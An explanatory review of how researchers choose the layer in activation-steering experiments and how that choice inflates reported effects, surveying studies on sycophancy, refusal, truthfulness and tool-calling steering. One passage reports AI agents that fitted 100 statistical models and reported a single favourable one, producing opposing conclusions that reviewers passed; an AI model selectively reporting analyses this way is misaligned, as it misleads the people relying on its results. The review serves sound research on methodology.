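# Layer selection as a researcher degree of freedom in activation-steering experiments

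## Steering experiments and the choice of layer

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour at run time by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns input text into the next word. It requires no retraining, and the change ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, to switch refusals on and off, and to raise or lower sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers on steering and closely related methods.

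A language model has dozens of layers, and the experimenter has to choose where to add the vector. No theory identifies the right layer, so experimenters usually run a layer sweep, in which they repeat the same steering experiment at many layers and keep the layer where steering worked best. This is a sensible way to find a good layer, but it gives a poor measure of how good that layer is, at least when experimenters use the same examples to choose the layer and to evaluate it.

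### Layers, the residual stream and the steering vector

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a small neural network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as connected by a residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the output of all earlier layers. Each layer's output stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. After the last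 layer, the model turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are often used in steering experiments, have 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

A common recipe for the steering vector is a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, take a question with two answer options, one of which shows the behaviour of interest, and make two copies of the prompt. One copy ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer, say, and the other with the letter of its opposite. They run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at layer ℓ, at the position of the answer letter. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the two recorded activations, the steering vector over N such pairs is

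v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

The two prompts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so the subtraction removes the topic and wording they share. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) also randomise which letter stands for the behaviour, because otherwise the vector might encode only "A rather than B". The method is crude, but it steered best in six of the seven comparisons of such methods that Wehner and colleagues collected.

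Steering itself is one addition. While the model processes a new prompt, the experimenter takes the residual stream h at layer ℓ and replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it. All the later layers then run as usual on the altered stream. Panickssery and colleagues give the example of a user who proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B at strength 2, the model called this a great idea. At strength −2 it advised against it on health grounds.

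The vector v is computed from activations at layer ℓ, so a sweep over 32 layers changes both the vector and the layer where it is added.

### What the experimenter has to decide

Varying only the layer and the strength already gives many combinations to test. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tries 22 layers (10 to 31) at five strengths, or 110 steered runs for every behaviour in every model. Limiting the sweep to those 22 layers is also a choice, though a well-motivated one, since earlier work had found little effect outside the middle of the network.

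Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token, and Hundia and colleagues add it at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. Free-text training answers have no single answer letter at which to record activations, so Hundia and colleagues compare three substitutes: activations averaged over the whole answer, those at its last token, and those at the last token before the answer begins. Trying all three across the full grid would raise the count from 110 to 330.

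Outcome measures differ just as much, and the layer that scores best on one may not score best on another. Panickssery and colleagues report the average probability that the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour. For free text, they report a score from 1 to 10 assigned by GPT-4. Hundia and colleagues report the share of questions on which the steered model gives the answer that shows the behaviour. Tan and colleagues subtract one answer's logit from the other's at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, then report the slope of a line through the results.

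The literature gives little guidance on many of these points. Wehner and colleagues reviewed the evidence on which prompt format works best, which token to read activations from, and which component of the network to steer, and answered "unclear" each time. This is a problem because they also found that small, seemingly insignificant changes in settings often cause large drops in performance.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

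In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting, which observations to exclude, which measures to combine and which conditions to compare. A researcher degree of freedom is a defensible choice that can change the reported result. For example, in roughly 30 articles from one journal, Simmons and colleagues found that the cut-offs for excluding reaction times as "too slow" ranged from 1 to 5 seconds, and none of those cut-offs was necessarily wrong.

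To see how much this flexibility matters, they simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often a researcher would still find one at the conventional 5% significance level. Freedom to choose between two correlated outcome measures (or their average) raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Combining four common freedoms raised it to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment and found that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). In their full account of the experiment, they report that they also used a third song, asked a dozen or so other questions, and checked the result after every ten or so participants. Without the adjustment for the age of each student's father, the p-value is 0.33.

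Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. Simmons and colleagues write that the behaviour is "not the by-product of malicious intent", and put it down to ambiguity about the best choice combined with the wish to find something. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, go further and argue that a researcher need not even try more than one analysis. They set out four ways of arriving at a test:

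- There is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- Several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- The researcher runs a single test, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.
- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

They target the third item on that list. A p-value describes what would happen over repeated samples, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with those other samples. But the researcher sees only one dataset, so every step seems like the only option.

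In steering experiments, a researcher who sweeps across layers and makes the best one the headline result is openly running many tests and reporting the best. The same selection also occurs less visibly. Suppose an experimenter tries layer 16 of a 32-layer model because the middle seems a natural place to start, sees a strong effect and stops. Only one experiment was run, but if layer 16 had failed, the experimenter would have tried layer 12 or layer 20 and given an equally good reason for the choice.

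*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies how models counteract a steering vector. The researchers had an interpretability tool for layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B but steered at layer 33, where the behaviour they were studying was clearer. They give a plausible reason, which is that an earlier intervention leaves more layers to correct it. They also acknowledge that choosing a layer because it gave favourable outcomes "could introduce bias", and note that they settled on layer 33 before running their main ablation experiments. Although they acted in good faith, the choice was still a researcher degree of freedom.

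Fraud means inventing or altering data, which a careful enough check can in principle expose. An undisclosed search leaves no such evidence, because the reported analysis was really run and may be sound. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same datasets and questions but opposite prior beliefs, let each agent fit 100 statistical models, and had it report one. The agents reported divergent and often opposing conclusions, yet 137 of the 160 reported analyses passed an AI review for major methodological errors. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40 and passed 31 by majority. The reviewers did not see the other 99 models each agent had fitted.

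Adjusting settings until a system works is normal in machine learning, and it does not distort the reported result as long as the result is measured on other data. Tan and colleagues split each dataset 40-10-50. They build the vector on the 40% and sweep all layers on the 10% (the selection data). They then fix the layer, at 13 for Llama 2 7B and 21 for a Qwen model, and measure steering on the remaining 50% (the test data). A frozen configuration is a layer, strength and vector fixed before anyone looks at the test data.

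Questions described as "held-out" may still have been used to choose the layer. Panickssery and colleagues evaluate on 50 held-out questions per behaviour, but those questions are held out only from the construction of the vector, and the sweep that picks the layer uses them too. The resulting bias is probably small, because the paper plots the effect at every layer and the curves for seven behaviours peak at similar depths, which would be unlikely to result from noise alone. Gelman and Loken argue that multiplicity is not a major problem when real differences are large and measurement is precise. Hundia and colleagues steered one model from 24% to 98% on questions about short-term rewards, and a search over 22 layers could not produce an increase that large from noise alone.

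### A running example

Most steering effects are smaller, and an invented example shows how searching over layers affects them. In the example, a model has 32 layers, with a difference-of-means vector meant to raise sycophancy at each one. The test is 100 two-choice questions, each with one sycophantic answer. Without steering, the model gives the sycophantic answer 50% of the time. This rate is assumed to be known exactly, so only the steered rate is uncertain. The experimenter steers at each layer in turn, always at the same strength, and records the effect as the percentage of sycophantic answers minus 50. Layer 14 has the largest effect, with 62 sycophantic answers, or +12 percentage points. Its relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, is 14/32, or about 0.44.

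These numbers are realistic. Hundia and colleagues measured sycophancy rates of 54%, 62% and 86% in three models without steering. Steering at the best layer raised those rates by 24, 12 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

The 12-point estimate is noisy. If steering at some layer changed answers without favouring sycophancy, the count over 100 questions would vary around 50 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. It would vary because the 100 questions are only a sample of those the experimenter might have asked, and a meaningless push will by chance flip more of them one way than the other. Layer 14 had the highest score partly by chance and perhaps partly because steering works better there. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, or selection inflation.

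### Four claims behind "steering works"

The experimenter in the example might now write that steering works at layer 14. That sentence can be read as at least four different claims, and the sweep supports some much more strongly than others.

The **existence** claim is that some layer of this model responds to the sycophancy vector. Searching across layers is proper here because the claim is about the whole set. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), which deals with steering along a single direction, points out that the right layer is rarely known in advance, so a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists at another. A fair comparison requires the 12-point effect to beat the best result that chance would produce over 32 layers, which is a higher bar than chance at one layer. The effect should also beat the same sweep with a null direction,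 such as a random vector, in case any push of that size changes the answers.

Selection inflation directly distorts claims about the size of an effect, such as "steering at layer 14 raises sycophancy by 12 points." Steering at that layer may raise sycophancy, but by less than 12 points. For example, the real effect could be 5 points, with the rest due to a lucky draw of questions. The remedy is to freeze the configuration and measure its effect on new questions.

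A steering effect at layer 14 does not establish that the model represents sycophancy there, even if the effect is measured precisely on fresh data. This is partly because a vector added at layer 14 remains in the residual stream, where layers 15 to 32 can read it. The effect shows that something downstream responds to the vector, but leaves open where the model normally computes sycophancy.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether successful steering at a location shows that the concept resides there. They used a 32-layer model with 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention steps. An established method uses simple classifiers to find the 16 heads whose activations best separate truthful from untruthful answers, and steers there. With the standard vectors, these heads beat randomly chosen sets of 16 by a wide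 margin (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). When Wang and Veitch instead optimised the edits for each location, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to what training across all the heads achieved. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five matched that result, and none of the five had stood out in the classifier test. The study covers one concept in one model, its optimised edits were more flexible than a fixed vector, and the selected heads kept a slight edge on multiple-choice scores. But if many locations work equally well under a good enough edit, success at one of them is very weak evidence of where the concept resides.

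Knowing which layers settle a feature also doesn't guarantee that steering there will work. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions that go wrong through a single plus or minus sign. They chose layers and a "sign direction" on 1,000 cases, then tested these fixed choices on 2,253 new ones. In all five models, the sign is mostly settled in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting the direction there flipped between 4% and 93% of the errors, depending on the model and the task. In Phi-4, the most resistant model, about 15 layers write the sign redundantly, and steering against it changed almost nothing.

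**Transfer.** The results of Agarwal and colleagues count against assuming that a finding in one model will hold in another. Their five models resemble each other in where the sign is decided but differ enormously in how far steering can change it. The sycophancy gains also varied between models, at 24, 12 and 2 points, though the model that gained 2 had started at 86% and had little room to rise.

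The claim is also ambiguous. It may mean that layer 14, or a relative depth of 0.44, will be a good place to steer in the next model, which one run could refute. Or it may mean only that a new sweep of the next model will find some layer that works. This second version is much weaker, because it repeats the existence claim with a new search for each model. A paper that reports the best layer separately for each of its models has evidence only for this weaker version. Most of the experiments in the survey by Wehner and colleagues used models with between 3 and 10 billion parameters, so a claim about much larger models extrapolates from small ones.

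## How researchers pick the steering layer

Some researchers choose the steering layer by its steering effect, while others use a different measurement or fix a depth before running any experiments. Published studies also differ in which examples they use to choose the layer, which they use to measure the effect, and what they report about the other layers. These details help a reader judge how far to trust the reported effect, and the choice of examples matters most.

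### Keeping the best layer of a sweep

Panickssery and colleagues tested their method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), with a layer sweep that later studies have copied. They built a steering vector at every layer of Llama 2 7B and 13B, added each one at strengths of −1 and 1, and compared how much the answers shifted. The effect was largest at and around layer 13 in the 7B model, and usually peaked at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

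Panickssery and colleagues used the same questions to choose the 7B model's layer and to measure the headline effect. But they report the 13B results at the same layer, 13, which is slightly below the peak of that model's own sweep, so those results, if anything, understate what steering can do in the 13B model.

Using one layer for all seven behaviours also leaves less room for luck than picking a separate layer for each. In the 13B model at layer 13, steering with a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer (the one that accepts correction by humans) from 0.57 to 0.83, but lowered that of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Picking the best layer for each behaviour might well have removed that small reversal from the paper. Readers can work this out because the paper plots the sweep for both models.

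*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extends the procedure to three sizes of Llama 2, testing a refusal vector at every layer of each. The models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so one pass at a single steering strength takes 152 experiments.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four ways of computing a steering vector, also on a 7B Llama chat model. For each vector, they chose the strength from six values between 0.5 and 3 on a validation set, then reported the result on separate test questions. They used layer 13 throughout, based on a side experiment in which they steered with the difference-of-means vector at different layers and at four places within a layer. They do not specify which questions that experiment used, so it is unclear whether the layer, like the strength, was chosen without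 using the test questions.

This probably matters little in practice. Tan and colleagues also chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B, using separate selection data, and three groups are unlikely to have chosen the same layer because of a lucky draw of questions. However, Im and Li took many of their questions from the same collections as Panickssery and colleagues, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

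### Choosing on validation data

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) kept layer selection separate from the measurement of results. For each of 13 chat models, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a difference-of-means vector at every layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate vector, so an 80-layer model with five positions would have 400 candidates.

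The researchers then scored the candidates on a validation set of 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. A good candidate had to reduce refusal when removed, increase refusal when added, and otherwise leave the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. The main results come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, which the researchers had filtered to remove overlap with the earlier sets.

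With only 32 validation examples, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the rule could easily miss the best of 400 candidates. A poor choice would yield a weaker vector, but it wouldn't inflate the reported effect, because that effect is measured on 100 new examples.

Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, used a looser version of this procedure. Their method steers several parallel answers away from one another to make them more varied. They picked layers using a 10% sample of each benchmark. On a benchmark where models write tests for programs, they tried all 18 layers of a small Gemma model and all 28 of a small Qwen model, ranked the layers on five measures of correctness and coverage, and kept the layer with the best average rank. This was layer 3 in Gemma and layer 6 in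 Qwen.

The paper reports its full layer rankings, which most papers don't, and the Qwen ranking is uneven. Layer 6 came first with an average rank of 2.6, but layer 5 came 20th out of 28 and layer 7 was in the middle. In the CAA sweep, the best layer's neighbours also did well, as expected when adjacent layers work on nearly the same residual stream. Layer 6's lead over its neighbours could reflect something special about that layer, but noise in a small sample would produce the same pattern.

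Zhu and colleagues do not make clear whether their headline runs excluded the 10% sample. If the runs included it, any bias is limited, because the other 90% of the data was not used to choose the layer. Overstating the result by 5 points on the sample would raise the average over the whole benchmark by only about half a point. The reported gains are far larger. At the highest sampling temperature (which sets how randomly the model picks each token), steering raised the share of program lines covered by Qwen's tests from 60% to 91%.

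### Fixing one relative depth for every model

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose their layer in advance. They tested whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations also best steers the model towards it. In all three models they used a relative depth of about 0.44, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B. If they chose the layer without using any steering results, the choice did not inflate the steering effects they measured.

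Readers have only Sadeghi and Becker's word that they chose the layer in advance, but an appendix makes this easy to believe. It repeats the measurements at ten depths, from 1/8 to 7/8 of the network. For steering towards truthfulness, measured by the change in the margin between the true answer and the best false one, the chosen layer had the largest effect in Qwen and Gemma. In Llama, the effect was 0.455 at layer 10 but 0.333 at the chosen layer, 14. For steering towards positive sentiment, the chosen layer was not the best in any model. In Qwen its effect was 0.589, less than half of the 1.359 at layer 28. These comparisons are rough, since Sadeghi and Becker allowed a different amount of side effect at each layer. Still, someone who had picked the layer afterwards to get large effects would have picked differently in four of the six cases.

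The appendix also reports a conclusion that depends on the layer. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions running from a good detector of the concept to the plain difference of means. One of their hypotheses was that some direction in the series steers at least 10% better than the difference of means. To test it, they picked the best direction on one half of the held-out data and measured it on the other half. For truthfulness, the hypothesis failed at the chosen layer in all three models, though Qwen came close with a gain of 9.6%. It held at other depths: two of the ten in Llama, six in Qwen and one in Gemma.

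A team that chose layer 16 of Llama instead of layer 14 could have reported the opposite conclusion in good faith. Some of the positive results mean little because they come from layers where the difference of means hardly steers truthfulness, so a small absolute gain looks large in relative terms. At layer 20 of Qwen, for example, the selected direction moved the margin by 0.302 and the difference of means moved it by 0.125, while at layer 14 both moved it by about 0.6.

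Their main finding is much more robust. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means than those detection favoured, so why they chose a depth of 0.44 matters little for this finding.

### Following a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to predict from layer 20 whether the model is about to refuse. Some researchers run probes at many layers and steer at a layer where the probe is accurate. This takes less compute than a steering sweep because the model processes each prompt only once.

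Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used a probe to study why Llama 3.3 70B sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering, as it did on 42 of 100 prompts. At every fourth layer, the probe predicted which the model would do from the activations just before the response began. Guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 63% at layer 0 and 74% at layer 20, then stayed between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76.

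Jalal-Kamali steered at layer 40 of 80, reasoning that it lies in the middle of this plateau and leaves half the network to act on the vector. But the plateau's midpoint is layer 56, and layer 40 is only the second of the 11 layers measured on the plateau. The probe therefore narrowed the choice to 11 nearly tied layers, and Jalal-Kamali probably picked layer 40 from among them because half the network remained after it.

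Jalal-Kamali computed the vector from 50 of the prompts and tested steering on the other 50. But the probe had used all 100, so the test prompts influenced the choice of layer. This overlap is less worrying than the one in the CAA sweep, because the selection was based on probe accuracy, and a layer that happens to have an accurate probe need not also have a lucky steering result. The effect is also large, with the share of clarifying questions rising from 40% to 86% at a strength of 12 and falling to zero at −12. The paper reports all seven strengths, including zero, so the strengths were not selectively reported. But it gives steering results only for layer 40, so it is unclear whether the other ten plateau layers would have worked as well.

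Sadeghi and Becker's ten-depth sweep suggests that a layer where probes work well may not be a good layer for steering. In their Llama model, the best truthfulness probe at layer 14 scored a random true answer above a random false one 96% of the time, and at layer 28 the figure was still 94%. Between those layers, the steering effect of the difference-of-means vector on truthfulness fell from 0.333 to 0.011. Someone who relied on the probe alone could have steered at layer 28, where the vector has almost no effect, and concluded that truthfulness in this model is hard to steer.

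### Other reasons for a layer

Sometimes the available tools determine the layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers can steer with the vector for a single feature. An autoencoder usually covers one layer, and training one for a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a layer for which someone else has already trained one.

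Choosing a layer this way doesn't inflate the effect, because the choice doesn't depend on steering results. But the layer may suit the behaviour badly, and researchers who notice this have a reason to switch to another, as happened in the study of resistance to steering. They are then free again to choose among the remaining layers.

A paper may also choose its "best layer" by a measure other than steering performance. *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) uses the term for layer 23 of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, the last of the model's 24 layers (counted from 0). Usman gave the model impossible coding tasks and followed up with messages in eight tones, such as calm, urgent or pressing for a shortcut. At each layer, Usman subtracted the average activation under the calm tone from the average under each other tone, and scored the layer by the lengths of the resulting vectors. The lengths stayed below 2.5 from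 layer 0 to layer 22, then jumped to between 24 and 41 at layer 23.

This score doesn't correct for the overall size of the activations, so the jump may only mean that they are larger at the last layer. Usman also points out that vector length was a poor guide to behaviour in the same experiment. The urgent tone produced the longest vector but led to shortcut language in 15% of runs, compared with 55% for the tone that pressed for a shortcut, which produced the shortest vector.

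The steering test was a pilot that used four two-choice prompts and steered only at layer 23. Adding the pressure vector should have made the model more likely to pick the shortcut. In the 0.8B model, the average probability of the shortcut fell from 15.8% to 11.8%. In a 2B model from the same family, it rose from 51.8% to 58.7%. Usman suggests that the larger model may have more coherent internal machinery for honesty, or that four prompts are too few to show a stable effect.

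The layer is another possible explanation. A vector added after the last layer can shift the scores of the next token, but no later layer can respond to it. This can't fully explain the result, since the 2B model moved in the expected direction with the vector at layer 23 too. Steering at a few earlier layers would have helped separate these explanations. Usman didn't use steering results to choose the layer, so selection inflation is not the problem in this pilot. But readers may take "best layer" to mean the layer where steering works best, which the study did not test.

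### How quickly the search grows

Every further setting multiplies the number of combinations. At their single chosen depth, Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions at six strengths, or 84 settings for each model and concept. Repeating all of that at ten depths would have taken 840. To save computing time they cut the directions to six, which leaves

10 depths × 6 directions × 6 strengths = 360 settings

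for each model and concept, and 2,160 across three models and two concepts.

Researchers can run many more settings than they choose among. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each steering strength disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text, then interpolated to find the effect of every direction at the same level of disturbance. This combined every six runs into one result, reducing 360 settings to 60 results for each model and concept. A researcher who ran the same grid and kept the best layer, direction and strength would be taking the maximum of all 360.

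Another way to shrink the search is to steer at every layer at once. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) does this in its main experiments, which use steered models to write examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers. The paper lists 14 settings a practitioner has to choose. Even with most of them fixed, four concepts, four ways of computing the vector, two models and ten strengths make 320 combinations. Trying 30 single layers for each would bring the total to 9,600.

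Deshpande and colleagues tuned their settings on separate validation prompts and reported results for the full range of configurations. Steering produced better training data than ordinary prompting for three of the four concepts, but only 41 of 136 configurations beat prompting. If they had published only the best configuration for each concept, readers would have seen the three successes but not that most configurations did not beat prompting.

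### What readers are told

The studies that steer at a single layer disclose quite different things about their choice:

| Study | What chose the layer | What the main steering result rests on | What readers see of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Steering effect on 50 questions per behaviour | The same questions | Steering effect at every layer |
| Im and Li | Steering effect on unspecified questions | Separate test questions | Steering effect at different layers, for one type of vector |
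| Arditi and colleagues | Score on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions | 100 new instructions of each kind | The selection rule and the set of candidates |
| Zhu and colleagues | Average rank on a 10% sample | The benchmark, possibly including the sample | Rank of every layer on the test-writing benchmark |
| Sadeghi and Becker | A relative depth fixed in advance | Held-out questions and reviews | Detection and steering at ten depths |
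| Jalal-Kamali | Probe accuracy on 100 prompts | 50 of those prompts | Probe accuracy across layers, steering at one |
| Usman | Length of the difference vector | Four two-choice prompts | Vector length at every layer, steering at one |

Of the seven, only Sadeghi and Becker clearly measured their main result on data they hadn't used to choose the layer and also report steering results for other layers. They set their layer without a search. Im and Li come close but don't specify which questions they used to choose their layer. Zhu and colleagues may have included the sample they used to choose the layer in their main runs.

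These seven studies show some of the ways researchers choose a layer, but because each gives some account of its choice, they cannot show how often researchers run a sweep and leave it out. A paper with an unreported sweep looks like one whose researchers tried only one layer, since both name a single layer and report its effect. Released code might reveal some of these sweeps, but not the quick early trials that researchers deleted.

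## Why the best layer differs between models, sizes and behaviours

Tan and colleagues selected layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of 40 in a Qwen model, which are fairly similar relative depths (0.41 and 0.53). Across other models and behaviours, the best reported layer ranges from a quarter of the way through the network to just before its end.

Noise in small samples accounts for some of this spread, but researchers have proposed four reasons for real differences. The model may not have formed the concept yet at an early layer. Too few layers may remain after a late one to act on the change. The same steering strength may be too weak at one layer and too strong at another. The vector may point in a direction that the model's output step can't turn into the right words. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and they don't all predict that the same layers will work best.

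### Detecting a concept is not enough

A model that reads "The opposite of hot is" has to combine several words before it can represent anything like "cold". A difference of means taken at a layer before this happens would mostly reflect which words the prompts contain, so adding it should have little effect.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured this with five kinds of prompt that have one-word answers: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the months, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. For each kind of prompt, Billa picked a target answer, such as "November" for sequences. At each layer, Billa added the difference between that layer's mean activations on prompts with the target answer and on the rest, then recorded how much the target's probability rose on prompts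 with other answers.

Probes trained on the same model were over 93% accurate at every layer, including layer 0, for all five kinds of prompt, but steering at the early layers did nothing. For sequences, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the probability of "November" by 0.004, while the best layer raised it by 0.350.

Billa's explanation is that each activation contains 2,304 numbers, so a probe can find a direction that separates two groups of prompts whether or not the model uses that direction. The 93% may also be less impressive than it sounds, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have "November" as their answer. If the probe learned to tell those 10 from the rest, it could score 98% by always guessing "not November". Either way, steering at the early layers failed. The probe was more useful for arithmetic, where steering at the layer with the highest probe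 score achieved 0.113 out of a possible 0.130.

Billa also estimated when each concept forms by training a small neural network at every layer to adjust the activation so that the model's output step gives the right answer. These networks recovered more than half of the answers starting at layer 1 for sequences, layer 7 for geography, layer 11 for arithmetic, layer 19 for word changes and layer 20 for analogies. These estimates may be too early, since the added network can compute part of the answer itself instead of finding one the model already has. But they suggest that different concepts become available at very different depths within one model.

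### Alignment with the output

If sequences are available from layer 1, late formation can't explain why steering them fails until much later. Billa proposes that difference-of-means steering works only once the concept lines up with the model's output projection, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token.

To measure this, Billa used the logit lens, which applies the output step to an intermediate layer as if the remaining layers did not exist. For layer ℓ,

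A(ℓ) = share of prompts where W · norm(h_ℓ) gives the correct token the highest score

where W is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer. The argument for using A(ℓ) to predict steering is that the output step is roughly linear. If C stands for that step and d for the steering vector, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

and steering should raise the target only if C(d) gives the target token a high score.

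In Gemma-2-2B, A(ℓ) was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed the same pattern, raising the target's probability by at most 0.006 at layer 13, the middle of the network, and by 0.08 to 0.35 at the best layers. Billa also steered prompts about London towards "Paris". With steering at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13 did not change its text.

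Steering at the layer with the highest A(ℓ) matched or nearly matched the best layer for four of the five kinds of prompt. The exception was geography, where this rule picked the last layer and had almost no effect. In another comparison in the same paper, Billa excludes the last layer, and the exception disappears. The exclusion is reasonable, because the logit lens is often unreliable at the last layer, but it is also a researcher degree of freedom. In that comparison, always steering at layer 24 achieved between 79% and 100% of the best possible effect. For one-word answers in this model, most of the benefit therefore comes from steering late, and choosing the layer by A(ℓ) adds little to that.

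A(ℓ) is better at predicting which concepts can be steered at all. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, a concept's highest A(ℓ) correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Excluding concepts that score near zero on both measures lowered the correlation to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but it was still 0.84 in Llama 8B. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted steering effects in Llama 8B, with a correlation of 0.85. Findings about which concepts are steerable may therefore transfer to a new model more easily than a layer number does.

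The approximation behind A(ℓ) ignores everything the remaining layers do, so it should be most accurate near the end of the network. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They steered models from calling one tool to another, such as from a weather tool to a search tool, and tested all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools. They then removed the parts of each steering vector that directly raise the scores of the tool names, and rescaled the remainder to the original length. At the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched, while at selected middle layers 92% to 100% of the original switches remained.

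They chose those middle layers because the steering vector's advantage over a vector that only raises the target's score was largest there. They used the same requests to choose the layers and measure the effect, but the advantage remained when they tested different requests at the same layers. So alignment with the output seems necessary at the end of the network but not in the middle, where later layers can turn the vector's effect into words. This also fits Billa's own test of refusal in a 16-layer Llama model, where steering worked from layer 8 onwards.

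### How many layers remain

If the experimenter adds the vector only once, at the end of the prompt, steering at the last layer affects only the next token. The edit can't reach later tokens because no attention step follows it.

Wu and colleagues encountered this limit with four tools whose names all begin with "get". When they steered a weather request towards the news tool, the target's first token was "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then completed the weather tool's name. This limit alone prevented steering in 45 of the 210 pairs. An edit at an earlier layer can influence later tokens through the attention steps that follow it. Adding the vector again at every new token also reduces the problem, so the best layer may depend on which tokens the experimenter steers.

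Despite this limit, steering worked best at the last layer in their tests. Sadeghi and Becker, by contrast, found that their truthfulness vector had almost no effect at layer 28 of a 32-layer Llama model. The outcome measures probably explain much of the difference in results. A tool call often depends on the first token of a name, and Billa's prompts have one-token answers, so raising one token's score is enough. Truthfulness can't be reduced to a single word, and a vector added late leaves the model few layers in which to turn a general shift towards truthfulness into the right words for each question.

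However, having more layers after the steered one is not always an advantage. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* suggests that larger models may "drown out" a steering vector through the extra computation that follows it. This is based on an analogy with human thinking, and no experiment in the paper tests it. The study of resistance to steering used a similar idea, steering early so that the model had enough layers left to correct the push. No one has yet shown how many remaining layers are enough or too many.

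### The same strength is a different dose

The norm, or length, of the residual stream usually grows with depth because each layer adds to it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) report norms of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 15 would be 20% of the stream's length at layer 22 but only 8% at layer 24. A sweep that adds a vector of fixed length at every layer therefore makes a smaller relative change at deeper layers.

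Scaling the push to the norm may not equalise its effect across layers. Khan and colleagues steered with sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal, in a set-up where the push also scales with the norm at the chosen layer. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 as at layer 22, and the model's text became incoherent. Relative to the residual stream, the push should have been about the same size at both layers. If that description of the set-up is complete, pushes of equal relative size can still have very different effects.

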